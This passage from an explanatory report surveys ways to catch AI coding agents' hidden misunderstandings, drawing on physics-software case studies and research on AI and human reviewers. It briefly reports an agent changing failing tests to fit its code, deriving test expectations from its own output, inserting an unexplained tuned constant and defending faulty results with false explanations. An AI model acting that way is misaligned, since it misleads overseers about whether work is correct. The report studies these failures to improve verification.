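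It helps to record where each statement in the specification came from. "The owner confirmed this with a receipt" deserves more trust than "inferred from the name of a field", but a later session can't tell them apart if both are presented as facts. Attaching a confirmed example to each important rule also gives the next agent something to test besides the rule's wording.

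## Finding a misunderstanding in finished work

Questions and plans can all fail to reveal an agent's false belief, so people also need ways to find it after the agent has finished. People need the program because they don't know the right answer for most inputs, which makes its output hard to check. But they may still be able to tell from the subject what the answer must be in a few simple cases, or how two answers must be related.

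In *spectroxide*, Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma (2026) describe supervising Claude Code while it wrote a second physics program, producing about 12,000 lines of code and more than 950 tests. The program calculates how energy released in the early universe distorts the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Unlike in the CLAX-PT project, Claude Code had no complete open-source program to copy from or test against. Baker and colleagues list five errors that passed every automated test. They call all five bugs, but some look like misunderstandings of the physics.

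### Testing away from the familiar conditions

An agent tends to adjust its code until it works under the conditions it keeps testing, so an error may appear only under other conditions. A tester can list the conditions that the existing tests share, then change them one at a time and in combination, starting with those that real users will need. For the returns program, the tests may all use one company over a single year without a stock split. The tester could add randomly chosen companies and much longer periods, which would probably include a split. Hiding some of these cases from the agent prevents it from adjusting the code to fit them too.

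One error in the microwave background program made bremsstrahlung, a process in which electrons emit light as they pass charged particles, about 100 billion times too weak. When energy enters the early universe as heat, another process dominates, so the mistake hardly affected results for that case. The physicists found it when they simulated adding light directly and compared the output with published work.

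New conditions don't help expose a false belief that gives equally plausible results everywhere. In the online shop, orders from other months would look as plausible as the first ones, because all the totals include tax.

### Limiting cases with known answers

A limiting case is an input so simple or extreme that knowledge of the subject is enough to work out the answer. A share whose price never changes and that pays no dividends has a return of zero, and one that becomes worthless has a return of −100 percent. The tester sets one quantity to zero or makes it very large, then writes down the expected result and the reason for it before running the program. Any difference between the expected and actual results, however small, needs an explanation. A related test is to set a tuned constant to zero, as was done with the 0.27 in CLAX-PT.

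Thermal equilibrium is a useful limiting case for checking calculations of the microwave background, because matter then emits and absorbs light at the same rate at every frequency, and the net change must be zero. The amount of light *n* at frequency *x*, in suitable units, is then 1/(*e*ˣ − 1). The correct formula for the net change contains the factor 1 − *n*(*e*ˣ − 1), which is zero for this *n*. The agent had written 1 − *n*, which is generally not zero. As a result, the program gave 0.66 for a central quantity that should have been about 1.16. A run that started in equilibrium should have exposed the error.

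Another limiting case is a universe in which nothing releases any extra energy. The expansion of the universe cools matter faster than it cools radiation, so a very small distortion should remain. The agent had written one term in the wrong form, which kept the electrons at exactly the temperature of the radiation, and the program would have reported no distortion. The existing tests missed this because they added enough energy to produce effects thousands of times as large. The physicists noticed the error only when they read the equation in the draft of their paper. Someone without their training might have expected no distortion and approved the result.

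### Relations that must hold between outputs

A tester who knows no right answers may still know how the answer should respond to a change in the input. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, explains that three researchers proposed a method based on this idea in 1998 and called it metamorphic testing. It has four steps:

1. Choose an input, which can be real or random.
2. Change it in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer.
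3. Run the program on both versions.
4. Report a failure if the two outputs do not have the expected relation.

A stock split is a good example, because it must leave an investor's return unchanged. The tester takes a price history without a split and makes a second version with a 2-for-1 split before the last day, halving the price from then on:

| | First price | Last price | Final value of 10 shares bought at the start | Return the program reports |
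|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a split | 100 | 110 | 10 × 110 = 1,100 | 10% |
| With a 2-for-1 split | 100 | 55 | 20 × 55 = 1,100 | −45% |

The two returns should be equal, so the program is wrong. The tester could tell this without knowing that 10 percent was right. The same relation holds for any price history, so a script can check it on thousands of them. A 3-for-1 split would also expose the shortcut of doubling any price that has halved.

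The second version has to record the split, because a fall to 55 could otherwise be mistaken for a crash. If the program accepts only prices, it can't take the split as input, and no change to the formula will make it pass the test for every stock. The test has then exposed the false belief that prices alone are enough to calculate the return.

An agent that overlooked splits is unlikely to propose the relation that a split leaves the return unchanged, and other true relations would not reveal the error. For example, converting all the prices to another currency at a fixed rate should also leave the return unchanged, and the faulty program passes that test. It helps to ask a specialist, or a model that hasn't seen the code, which events change a share's price without changing the value of a holding.

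Relations can also reveal a misread request. If the shop's owner wants free delivery to depend on the price before tax, changing the tax rate should not change which orders qualify. But in the finished program, an order for 90 euros of goods ships free at a 20 percent tax rate and not at zero. The owner can confirm or reject the relation without reading any code.

In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) measured how well such tests work. An optimization model is a mathematical description of a planning problem, such as how to deliver goods as cheaply as possible with a given number of trucks. Li and Hai used relations that follow from mathematical theory. For example, a larger budget can't make the best plan worse, and if nobody needs any deliveries, the cost should be zero.

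The new tests raised no false alarms on models that correctly represented the problem. An earlier method, which flagged a model if its result moved by less than 5 percent after an extreme change, wrongly flagged 54.9 percent of them. The new tests detected 56.1 percent of the main types of error, but they have some provable blind spots. If a model gives a cost in the wrong unit, raising that cost still raises the total, so changing that number alone doesn't reveal the error. Swapping all of one product's figures with those of an interchangeable product can reveal it, because the total should stay the same.

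The zero false alarm rate applies when the tester knows what each number in the request means. In practice, a language model has to work this out from the text. When Li and Hai examined flagged models whose final answer matched the benchmark's, only 23.2 percent of the flags pointed to a real fault in the model's structure. Many of the other flags came from misreading the text.

### Tracing constants and assumptions to a source

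A reviewer can also list every constant, conversion factor and assumption in the code and ask where each came from. The next step is to open the source and confirm that it applies here. For the shop, part of the list might look like this:

| Item in the code | Source the agent gives | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Free delivery starts at 100 euros | The owner's message | The message doesn't say whether tax counts |
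| Order totals exclude tax | The name of a field | A receipt for 90 euros of goods shows a total of 108 |
| The tax rate is 20 percent | The tax office's website | The rate is correct |
| The tax report subtracts 400 euros for refunds | None | The month's actual refunds come to a different amount |

Items without a source need attention first, especially if changing them has a large effect on the output. A general rule against unexplained numbers is not enough. Nguyen had a written rule against "fudge factors" from the start of the physics project, but the agent still added the 0.27, presenting it as a free parameter in an existing formula. Unlike the 0.27, the calculation's other free parameters each represent a specific physical effect. Checking what each new number represents, as in the physics audit Nguyen suggested, would be a stricter test.

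Checking a formula's units is a quick way to find mistakes in it. The bremsstrahlung coefficient should have been a pure number, but the agent had divided it by the density of electrons, which gave it units of cubic meters. Baker and colleagues report that physics errors became noticeably rarer and less serious after they required the agent to check units, though they didn't measure this. The agent could usually do the check correctly when asked.

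The expected values in tests need sources too. The bremsstrahlung error went undetected through 375 tests because the agent had taken every relevant expected value from the program's own output. Baker and colleagues write that a single test with an independently calculated value would have caught it.

Tracing works less well for something the agent left out. The returns program contains no constant for stock splits, so the reviewer has to realize on their own that the program assumes one share always represents the same fraction of the company.

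### Warning signs while the agent works

A misunderstanding can show up in the history of the work as a series of repairs that each fix one output and break another. Suppose a shop charges 3 euros per parcel plus 2 euros per kilogram, but the agent believes that the charge depends only on weight. The correct charges are 5 euros for one kilogram and 7 euros for two. If the agent sets the rate at 5 euros per kilogram, the first charge is right and the second is wrong. Changing the rate to 3.50 fixes the second but breaks the first. No rate gets both right, because the agent's formula has no fixed charge. The agent's repairs followed this pattern during the long stall in the physics project, improving one multipole while making another worse.

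A script can help detect the pattern by recording the error in every output after each repair, not just in the output the agent is working on. If the largest error has not fallen for 5 to 10 sessions, the threshold Nguyen proposed, a person should look at the whole history.

A general request to reconsider the design did not help in the physics project, so the person needs to ask something more specific. A list of the designs the agent rejected at the start may help, since in that project it would have included the right one.

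Untested explanations for strange results are another warning sign. When the physicists questioned the missing bremsstrahlung, Claude argued that another process always dominated, which was false but fitted the faulty output. Baker and colleagues consider this habit the most dangerous they encountered, because it delays the search for the real cause. A supervisor can ask for a test that would give a different result if the explanation were false. Claude also tended to change failing tests to fit the code, so a person should review any change to a test's expected value.

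### What AI reviewers catch and miss

A reviewer that didn't write the code has no earlier explanation to defend. However, most studies of AI review count all defects together, so they give only indirect evidence about misunderstandings.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a defect that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9 percent of the defects in its first five comments. It found 79.6 percent of those human reviewers had originally caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed. The study did not measure false alarms.

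Reviewers' odds of finding a defect were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowing the rest of the project or running the program. Most misunderstandings of an existing system probably fall in the second group. In two large private code collections, where only 23 percent of the defects were visible in the changed lines, reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5 percent.

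Six leading models opened the file containing the defect in 95.6 percent of reviews but identified the defect in only 56.2 percent. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both said it worked as intended. The models ran code in only about 8 percent of their steps.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured false alarms as well. They gave three current Claude models 90 AI-written patches (small code changes) for Django, a tool for building websites. By stricter standards, 55 of the patches were wrong, although all had passed the original tests. The reviewers could read and run the code, and the researchers varied how much effort they used:

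| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted: low / high effort | Correct patches rejected: low / high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% / 45% | 6% / 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 49% | 6% / 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 51% | 6% / 11% |

If one patch in six is wrong before review, 83 percent of patches are correct. Among those that Opus accepts at high effort, the share rises to 91 percent, but the other 9 percent are still wrong.

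It is less clear how many of the accepted patches failed to do what the user asked. Another model judged that the original request clearly required the disputed behavior in 6 of the 55 cases and did not require it in 32. At high effort, Opus accepted the patch in 1 of those 6 cases and 17 of those 32. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had described the fault. An AI reviewer can therefore notice a behavior without knowing whether the user wants it, which is the usual difficulty with a misread request. No person checked these judgments, and two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that relies on AI reviewers.

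Two other measures, the share of comments that are useful and the rate of correct rejections, can overstate the quality of a review. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) rated 78 percent of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1 percent of the known defects. The best systems in that study, none of which ran the code, found about a third of them. A reviewer can also reject faulty code for the wrong reason. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), when models correctly rejected programs that contained unwanted extra logic, 55 percent of their explanations named a different kind of fault. A developer who follows such an explanation may repair the wrong thing.

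These results suggest that the reviewer should start in a new session with the request, the code and some real data, but without the author's explanation. It should list what the code assumes, run examples that would give a different result if an assumption were false, and only then compare its findings with the author's account. Using a different model may help, although it can share the first model's errors.

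Baker and colleagues had separate agents, including OpenAI's Codex, review the code. They told the agents that someone else had written it and asked them for a critical rebuttal. The agents found real faults, along with false alarms that a physicist had to rule out. They also missed an important fault. After Claude corrected the cooling error, the reviewing agents checked that part of the program and reported no remaining problems. The results still disagreed with published tables, but the agent that had written the code dismissed the difference as expected. One of the physicists then checked how the electron temperature changed over time, which led to the discovery of a second error in the same calculation.

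### What a formal proof settles

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification for every allowed input. A separate program, called a proof checker, verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents a nonsensical proof, because the checker will reject it. A proof covers far more inputs than any set of tests, but it doesn't show whether the specification is right.

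In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small programs that testers use to feed random data into the libraries. The proofs show that these programs finish without crashing or misusing memory, for inputs under 64 megabytes and within a mathematical model of the computer and its operating system.

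This is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. But an image library could satisfy the same specification and still produce the wrong picture. A proof that the returns program never crashes would not rule out its reporting a 50 percent loss after a split. Neither would a proof that it always applies the agent's formula correctly, because the false belief is in the formula itself.

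Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes an error in a specification. Cryspen maintains a library that includes ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. One step in the standard multiplies a number *x* by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round correctly by adding half the divisor, here 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing and then dropping the remainder. The specification instead added 1664, which is correct in a neighboring function that divides by 3329.

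If *d* is 4 and *x* is 0, the specification gives 1664/16 = 104, but the right answer is 0. Testing this limiting case by hand would have revealed the error, which had been in the specification since August 2024. Symbolic Software is in a bitter public dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

Cryspen's code used the right formula but the specification didn't, so an attempt to prove that they matched should have failed. But the project's settings made the proof tool accept that step without checking it. If an agent had written the code from the specification, both could have contained the same error, and a complete proof could have succeeded.

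A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, reports that feeding random data to a verified file-compression program exposed a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language used for the proof. A forum discussion, bumbledraven's *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), quotes the post's author as attributing a second flaw, which could stop the program from working, to "a missing specification". The proof itself was sound in both cases.

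Even a very short specification can be wrong. The function "leftpad" adds characters to a text until it reaches a given length. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses an argument that most versions of leftpad that have been proved correct contain bugs. Length can mean the number of bytes, the number of characters or the width on a screen, and a proof can't show which the user needs.

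A specification therefore needs the same checks as a program. A reviewer can try it on limiting cases and examples that the user has confirmed, trace its constants to their sources, and make sure the proof tool checked every step.

### Matching the check to the misunderstanding

Which check to try first depends on where the false belief probably lies. No study has compared all of these methods on the same misunderstandings, so the entries below are judgments based on how each method works and on the cases above.

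| Check | Misunderstood request | Misunderstood system | Misunderstood subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test conditions | Weak, unless the user looks at the results | Good with varied real data from the system | Good if published results or a reference program exist |
| Limiting cases | Good if the user says what should happen | Good for empty, missing or extreme data | Very good if someone knows the correct limit |
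| Relations between outputs | Good if the user confirms the relation | Good if the relation depends on how the system works | Very good if someone knows a relation that the false belief breaks |
| Tracing constants and assumptions | Shows which readings the user never confirmed | Very good, because the code and data can settle the question | Good for unexplained numbers, weak for omitted facts |
| Stalls and repairs that break other outputs | Weak if the tests repeat the misreading | Good if some tests fail | Good if some tests fail |
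| AI review | May notice the behavior without knowing whether the user wants it | Weaker when the evidence lies outside the changed code | Mixed, because a wrong formula can look plausible |
| Formal proof | Helps only if the specification states what the user meant | Helps only if the proof's assumptions match the real system | Helps only if the specification states the subject's rules correctly |

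## What human domain expertise adds

Many of these checks work well only if someone knows a correct limit, a true relation or a reliable source. That suggests an argument for having a specialist supervise an agent's work:

- Some misunderstandings pass every available check.
- Noticing them takes knowledge of what a right answer must be like.
- Agents often don't question their own results.
- Someone with the necessary knowledge therefore has to look at the work.

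This argument requires a human specialist only if no other model, written rule or automatic routine could supply the same knowledge at the right moment. Physics projects provide the most detailed evidence that people are needed. But models now outperform experts at some research tasks and have found errors that human reviewers missed.

### What the physicists and the agents each caught

Baker and colleagues left Claude Code mostly on its own for the first two days of their microwave background project, with a general goal and a few key papers. In about 21 hours of active work, it wrote some 5,600 lines of code and 101 tests. It also reviewed its own code and found several errors, including a bremsstrahlung coefficient with the wrong units and a 40 percent discrepancy in how the expansion of the universe cools matter. So agents do sometimes question their own results, but two of the errors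 the physicists found later were in those same two calculations. Baker and colleagues don't say whether the agent's repairs had failed or it had introduced new errors afterward.

About three weeks of closer work followed. The physicists decided which processes to add and gave the agent a known result to test each one against. They judged its work mainly from plots and printed numbers, and rarely read the code. These are the main errors that they and the AI reviewers found:

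| Error | Who found it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Bremsstrahlung far too weak | Physicists | Comparing the output with published results |
| Wrong balance between emitted and absorbed light | Physicists | Noticing that a central quantity was about half its proper value |
| Correction for lost energy that created a false signal | Physicists | Physical reasoning |
| Absorbed energy returned to the light in the wrong form | Physicists | Physical reasoning |
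| No cooling of matter by expansion | Physicists | Reading the equation in their draft paper |
| Second error in the same cooling calculation | Physicists | Checking how the electron temperature changed |
| Out-of-date stored values | Reviewing agents | Reviewing the code |
| Mismatch between two calculations of energy | Reviewing agents | Reviewing the code |
| Example in the instructions that could not run | A referee's AI review | Reviewing the public project |
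| Correction missing from the Python copy of a formula | A referee's AI review | Reviewing the public project |

The agent clearly misunderstood what happens to the absorbed energy. When low-frequency light enters the early universe, matter soon absorbs it. The energy should heat the electrons, which pass it on to the remaining light and distort that light's spectrum. The agent instead put the energy back as a simple rise in the light's temperature. The total energy was right, so tests of energy conservation passed, but the distortion had the wrong shape.

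The program's step-by-step calculation leaks a little energy. To replace the lost energy, the agent added light with a spectrum that had no physical justification. Over hundreds of steps, the added light built up into a false version of one of the signals that the program was supposed to predict.

These errors passed every test the project had at the time, but a unit check alone would have exposed the weak bremsstrahlung. A misunderstanding can pass every check anyone has thought to run and still be detectable, but someone has to think of the right check.

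The physicists' knowledge helped most when they could state it as a specific expectation. Claude could trace an error efficiently when told that one process should be about 17 times as strong as another at a certain time, not 100 billion times. The hint about anisotropic damping had a similar effect in the CLAX-PT project. But when the physicists could say only that a spectrum looked wrong at low frequencies, the work stalled. Baker and colleagues also report that the models were poor at comparing plots, where the shape of a discrepancy can suggest its cause. For instance, a missing feature at low frequencies points to the processes that create light.

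However, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that some earlier studies describe checking the data by eye as successful, while others say it leads to overconfidence in wrong results.

Baker and colleagues conclude that domain expertise "is not optional", but their evidence comes from one project, which used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and did not compare models. The list omits any error that both the physicists and the agents missed. The tool had deleted the early session records, so the account relies on the history of code changes and the team's notes. The CLAX-PT project reached a similar conclusion, but the two conclusions aren't fully independent, because Mishra-Sharma worked on both the microwave background program and the one that CLAX-PT extends.

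### Why the project needed written conventions

The microwave background program depends on dozens of conventions, such as whether a rate applies to a volume of gas or to a single particle. Claude returned to wrong assumptions when a new session began, so the project kept a file of conventions, past decisions and known errors, which grew to several hundred lines. One entry recorded that the program's unit of time already cancels one factor of the electron density. The bremsstrahlung error was an unnecessary division by that density, so a note like this could help prevent it from recurring.

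People had to review the file periodically because some early entries recorded tentative conclusions that later proved wrong. Without these reviews, the file could have spread a false belief, as the note about the online shop's totals did.

Baker and colleagues also wrote a shorter guide for outside contributors to give to their agents. It explains the program's main pitfalls and requires every expected test value to come from an independent source, such as a published result or a conservation law. Contributors must name the source when they submit a change. Agents can now use some of what the physicists learned without asking them, but the physicists first had to find out which facts were worth writing down.

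### Knowledge of the subject and skill at programming

The physicists mainly contributed knowledge of the subject. The agent wrote the program in Rust, and Baker and colleagues say that people can extend it without being fluent in the language.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separates the two kinds of knowledge on a much larger scale, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session and rated how much the user knew about the task. An accountant who has never used Python would count as an expert if they told Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and caught a case the script got wrong.

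Sessions with novices reached "verified success" 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent. Most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise added little more.

This is a correlation, though Anthropic compared sessions of similar kinds and values. The two ratings also overlap, which is a more serious problem. The expertise rating depends partly on what users ask Claude to verify, and verified success requires evidence such as passing tests, saved work or the user's approval. Users who ask for more checks may therefore score higher on both. Work that contains a misunderstanding but passes its tests would also usually count as a success, as the shop's free delivery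 rule probably would. The figures are therefore weaker evidence that knowledgeable users catch hidden misunderstandings than that they get more work done.

Birgitta Böckeler's record of her own interventions gives a closer view of what supervisors notice. In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), part of a series by technologists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, she describes several months of work with the agents in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. She sorted the agents' missteps by how far their effects reached:

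- **Her own progress:** An agent blamed a failed build on its processor settings, when the real cause was a set of copied files built for the wrong type of processor. Böckeler had seen the problem many times and quickly redirected the agent.
- **The team's current work:** Agents misunderstood requirements that she had not described in detail. She writes that catching this took "just attention", not necessarily special experience as a developer.
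- **Later maintenance:** Agents wrote redundant tests and rebuilt components that already existed. Her more than 20 years of programming experience mattered most here.

The knowledge a supervisor needs therefore depends on what the agent has misunderstood. Böckeler's experience with similar systems helped her correct a wrong diagnosis, while correcting a misread request mainly required knowing what she wanted and paying attention. Her examples come from one person using tools from early 2025, and today's agents may need less correction of both kinds.

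### A plan that its owner did not understand

General experience may not help a supervisor who doesn't understand a particular plan. Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026) describes how Jochen Lillich, a former operations engineer, lost a day this way in August 2026. He had just connected Greenhouse, a website he was building, to the streaming service Twitch. His agent then proposed making the connection more resilient, in technical language he could not follow. He knew nothing about the login and notification systems involved, but trusted that the agent did and approved the work.

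The first attempt took hours, and a separate agent then judged the result too flawed to save. Lillich told the agent to try again in smaller steps, and it appeared to succeed, producing a lot of code with tests. But the code handled situations that a simple website would hardly ever face. Lillich asked for a review of whether its everyday usefulness justified the extra maintenance, and the review concluded that it didn't.

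The agent's main error was misjudging how much protection the website needed, which Lillich knew better than any Twitch specialist. A specialist might have recognized that the plan was excessive, but so might Lillich if he had asked which failures it would prevent and how often they happened. An AI reviewer gave him the right answer only after he asked whether the work was worthwhile. The case is stronger evidence that people should understand a plan before approving it than that they need a specialist.

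### Experts and novices as reviewers

Controlled experiments can show whether more skilled people catch more errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants had the full list of requirements and a warning in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

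Advanced programmers found and fixed 57 percent of these hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39 percent and beginners 17 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants rated their own skill, and only seven were advanced and six were beginners, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The results also reflect programming skill more than domain expertise, because the written requirements supplied most of what participants needed to know about each task.

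Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the error. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not.

Seeing the agent fail did not make people better at catching hidden errors overall. They caught 39 percent before a visible failure and 40 percent after one. A visible failure may have helped briefly, since people caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks that came directly after one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty.

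Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied people who had domain expertise but did not program. They showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI-generated analyses of a television company's sales, with plain-language explanations instead of code. They warned participants that the AI was often wrong and offered a bonus for finding the most mistakes.

Participants still missed serious flaws, including some within their own field. Most didn't notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays. They were better at spotting faulty logic than at noticing what the AI had left out. Another analysis was supposed to find the effect of prices between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed this, compared with eight of nine in a second survey that set out the AI's reasoning in separate steps.

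Knowing a subject is therefore not enough if the reviewer can't connect that knowledge to what the program does. The physicists could make that connection because they understood the equations and could read the plots. But Virk and Liu had no comparison group without marketing experience, so we can't tell from their results how much that experience helped. They also used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, though how hard an omission is to notice probably doesn't depend much on which model made it.

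Research on spreadsheets, which are often small programs written by specialists in other fields, gives mixed results:

- In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), professionals corrected 25 percent more formula errors than students had in an earlier experiment. A study from 1993 had found no such advantage for experts.
- *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes a comparison of people building spreadsheets. Business students with at least 250 hours of experience made errors about as often as beginners.
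- In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people found 54 of 97 errors, while two automatic checking programs did far worse.

According to the 2010 paper, a planning error happens in the developer's head and may leave nothing in the spreadsheet for a program to detect. But the programs in that paper looked for suspicious formulas and could not read a request or reason about its subject as a language model can. People missed 44 percent of the errors, which is a reason not to rely on a single reviewer.

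### Trusting too readily and understanding less

Supervisors may also miss errors because they rely too much on the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "automation bias", the tendency to trust automated output and discount information that contradicts it, and cites evidence of it in AI-assisted work such as medical diagnosis. Expertise may not protect against this bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that researchers have not settled whether inexperience makes it worse.

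People who delegate coding may also end up with less of the understanding they need to check the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

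Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did worse on questions about their own code, such as what a certain part was for or which functions it contained. The difference was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large. Students who pasted in the instructions or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

With the agent, programmers with less prior skill produced websites about as accurate as those of more skilled programmers, but understood the code less well. A manager who looked only at the websites could not have told which programmers were able to check them.

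When the students then had to extend their programs without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better than the others. Their advantage came from starting with more complete code, and after the researchers accounted for that, they did worse than the others.

The students didn't know they would have to answer questions, and they had less than an hour to build the game. Professionals who maintain a program for months may learn more about it. But in the survey reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 93.1 percent of 116 respondents said AI had solved a problem for them that they then did not understand. Only 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it.

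The physicists found serious errors without reading every line of code, so a line-by-line review isn't always necessary. They understood, independently of the agent, what the program should produce. Someone who learned about the subject only from the agent's explanations would lack that understanding and would probably accept the agent's false belief.

### Research tasks where models outperform experts

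If models judge research better than specialists do, the case for a human supervisor weakens. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 experts on eight machine learning problems. Each model or expert chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent wrote and ran the code. Models and experts had the same limit of 40 hours on one AI chip.

The researchers compared how much computing time a model and the best expert on each task needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model needed 10, they counted the model as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

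This is strong evidence that choosing a good experiment doesn't always take a human. But the tasks came with a reliable score, so a researcher with a wrong idea would soon see it fail. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method. Claude Opus 5.0's relative efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks were too few to rule out chance. The experts had worked with the scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who also lacked them.

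The experts were also better at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did this. Finding a misunderstanding takes a similar willingness to doubt a good result.

Models do less well when a computer can't score the outcome. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Most models did little better than guessing.

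The experts' judgments were unreliable too. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed only 53 percent of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent when the researchers counted only strongly held preferences, and to 77 percent when they also left out close calls. Some disagreements arose because one expert had misread a proposal, so a second specialist may be useful even when the first is highly qualified.

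*rTaste* (2026) tested agents that proposed experiments based on a recent paper. The agents forecast the results more accurately than a simple base rate, but they judged their own proposals less well. An agent may know a good deal about what should happen and still be a poor critic of its own plan. That is a reason to have a separate reviewer check the plan, but the reviewer could be another model.

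### Conceptual errors that AI found and people missed

Models have already found errors that human reviewers overlooked. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed AI reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. Several were impressed that the models had read the papers' code. One scientist wrote that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out", and added that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong. In another case, checking the code confirmed that information from the test data had leaked into the analysis.

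These models' advantage came as much from examining material that busy reviewers usually skip as from knowledge. Some of the scientists used Claude Code to check the AI's criticisms, so not every confirmation was independent of AI.

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared four Claude agents with human reviewers on 72 student projects that statistically analyzed data that change over time. The agents were good at catching invalid statistical methods, which the human reviewers often overlooked. Some of these errors were conceptual, not just coding mistakes. But the agents were consistently worse than the human reviewers at interpreting the statistics, suggesting better models and applying subject knowledge in their criticism. The human reviewers were graduate students, so the agents did not necessarily catch more than experienced statisticians would have.

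The physicists on the microwave background project missed errors in the secondary Python code because they had paid less attention to it. The referee's AI review found that the Python version of one formula used too simple a history of the early universe, leaving out helium's contribution and the small share of hydrogen that stayed electrically charged after the rest became neutral. The main Rust version was correct, but an earlier repair had not been made in the Python version. Baker and colleagues then added tests to compare the two versions at several hundred points, and the first run revealed five more differences. An AI reviewer can check such neglected code while the specialist concentrates on whether the main results make sense.

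### Knowledge that someone could write down

Much expert knowledge is already in textbooks and standards, or could be put into a project's notes. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, tested how well AI reviewers do without such help. He planted one error in each of several short functions and had AI tools review each function five times. Claude found every textbook programming error, such as a loop that stops too early. Errors that broke the conventions of a particular field were harder:

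| Planted error | Reviews that caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong method for estimating an interest rate between two known rates | Claude 0 of 5 |
| Reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft swapped | Gemini 5 of 5; Claude, Codex and Amazon Q 0 of 5 each |
| Medical code for an injury's external cause accepted as the main diagnosis | All four tools 0 of 5 |

In the aircraft case, Claude stated in all five reviews that the swapped times were the official rule. The code looked sound, so only someone who knew the rule or looked it up could have caught the error.

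Written examples of the correct behavior exposed every planted error when Zietsman ran them as tests. That comparison favors the examples, because their writer already knew where the errors were. In the first run, descriptions inside the code accidentally stated some of the conventions. The reviewer only had to compare the code with them, so Zietsman removed the descriptions and started again. This suggests that an expert who writes down such a convention once may not need to attend every later review.

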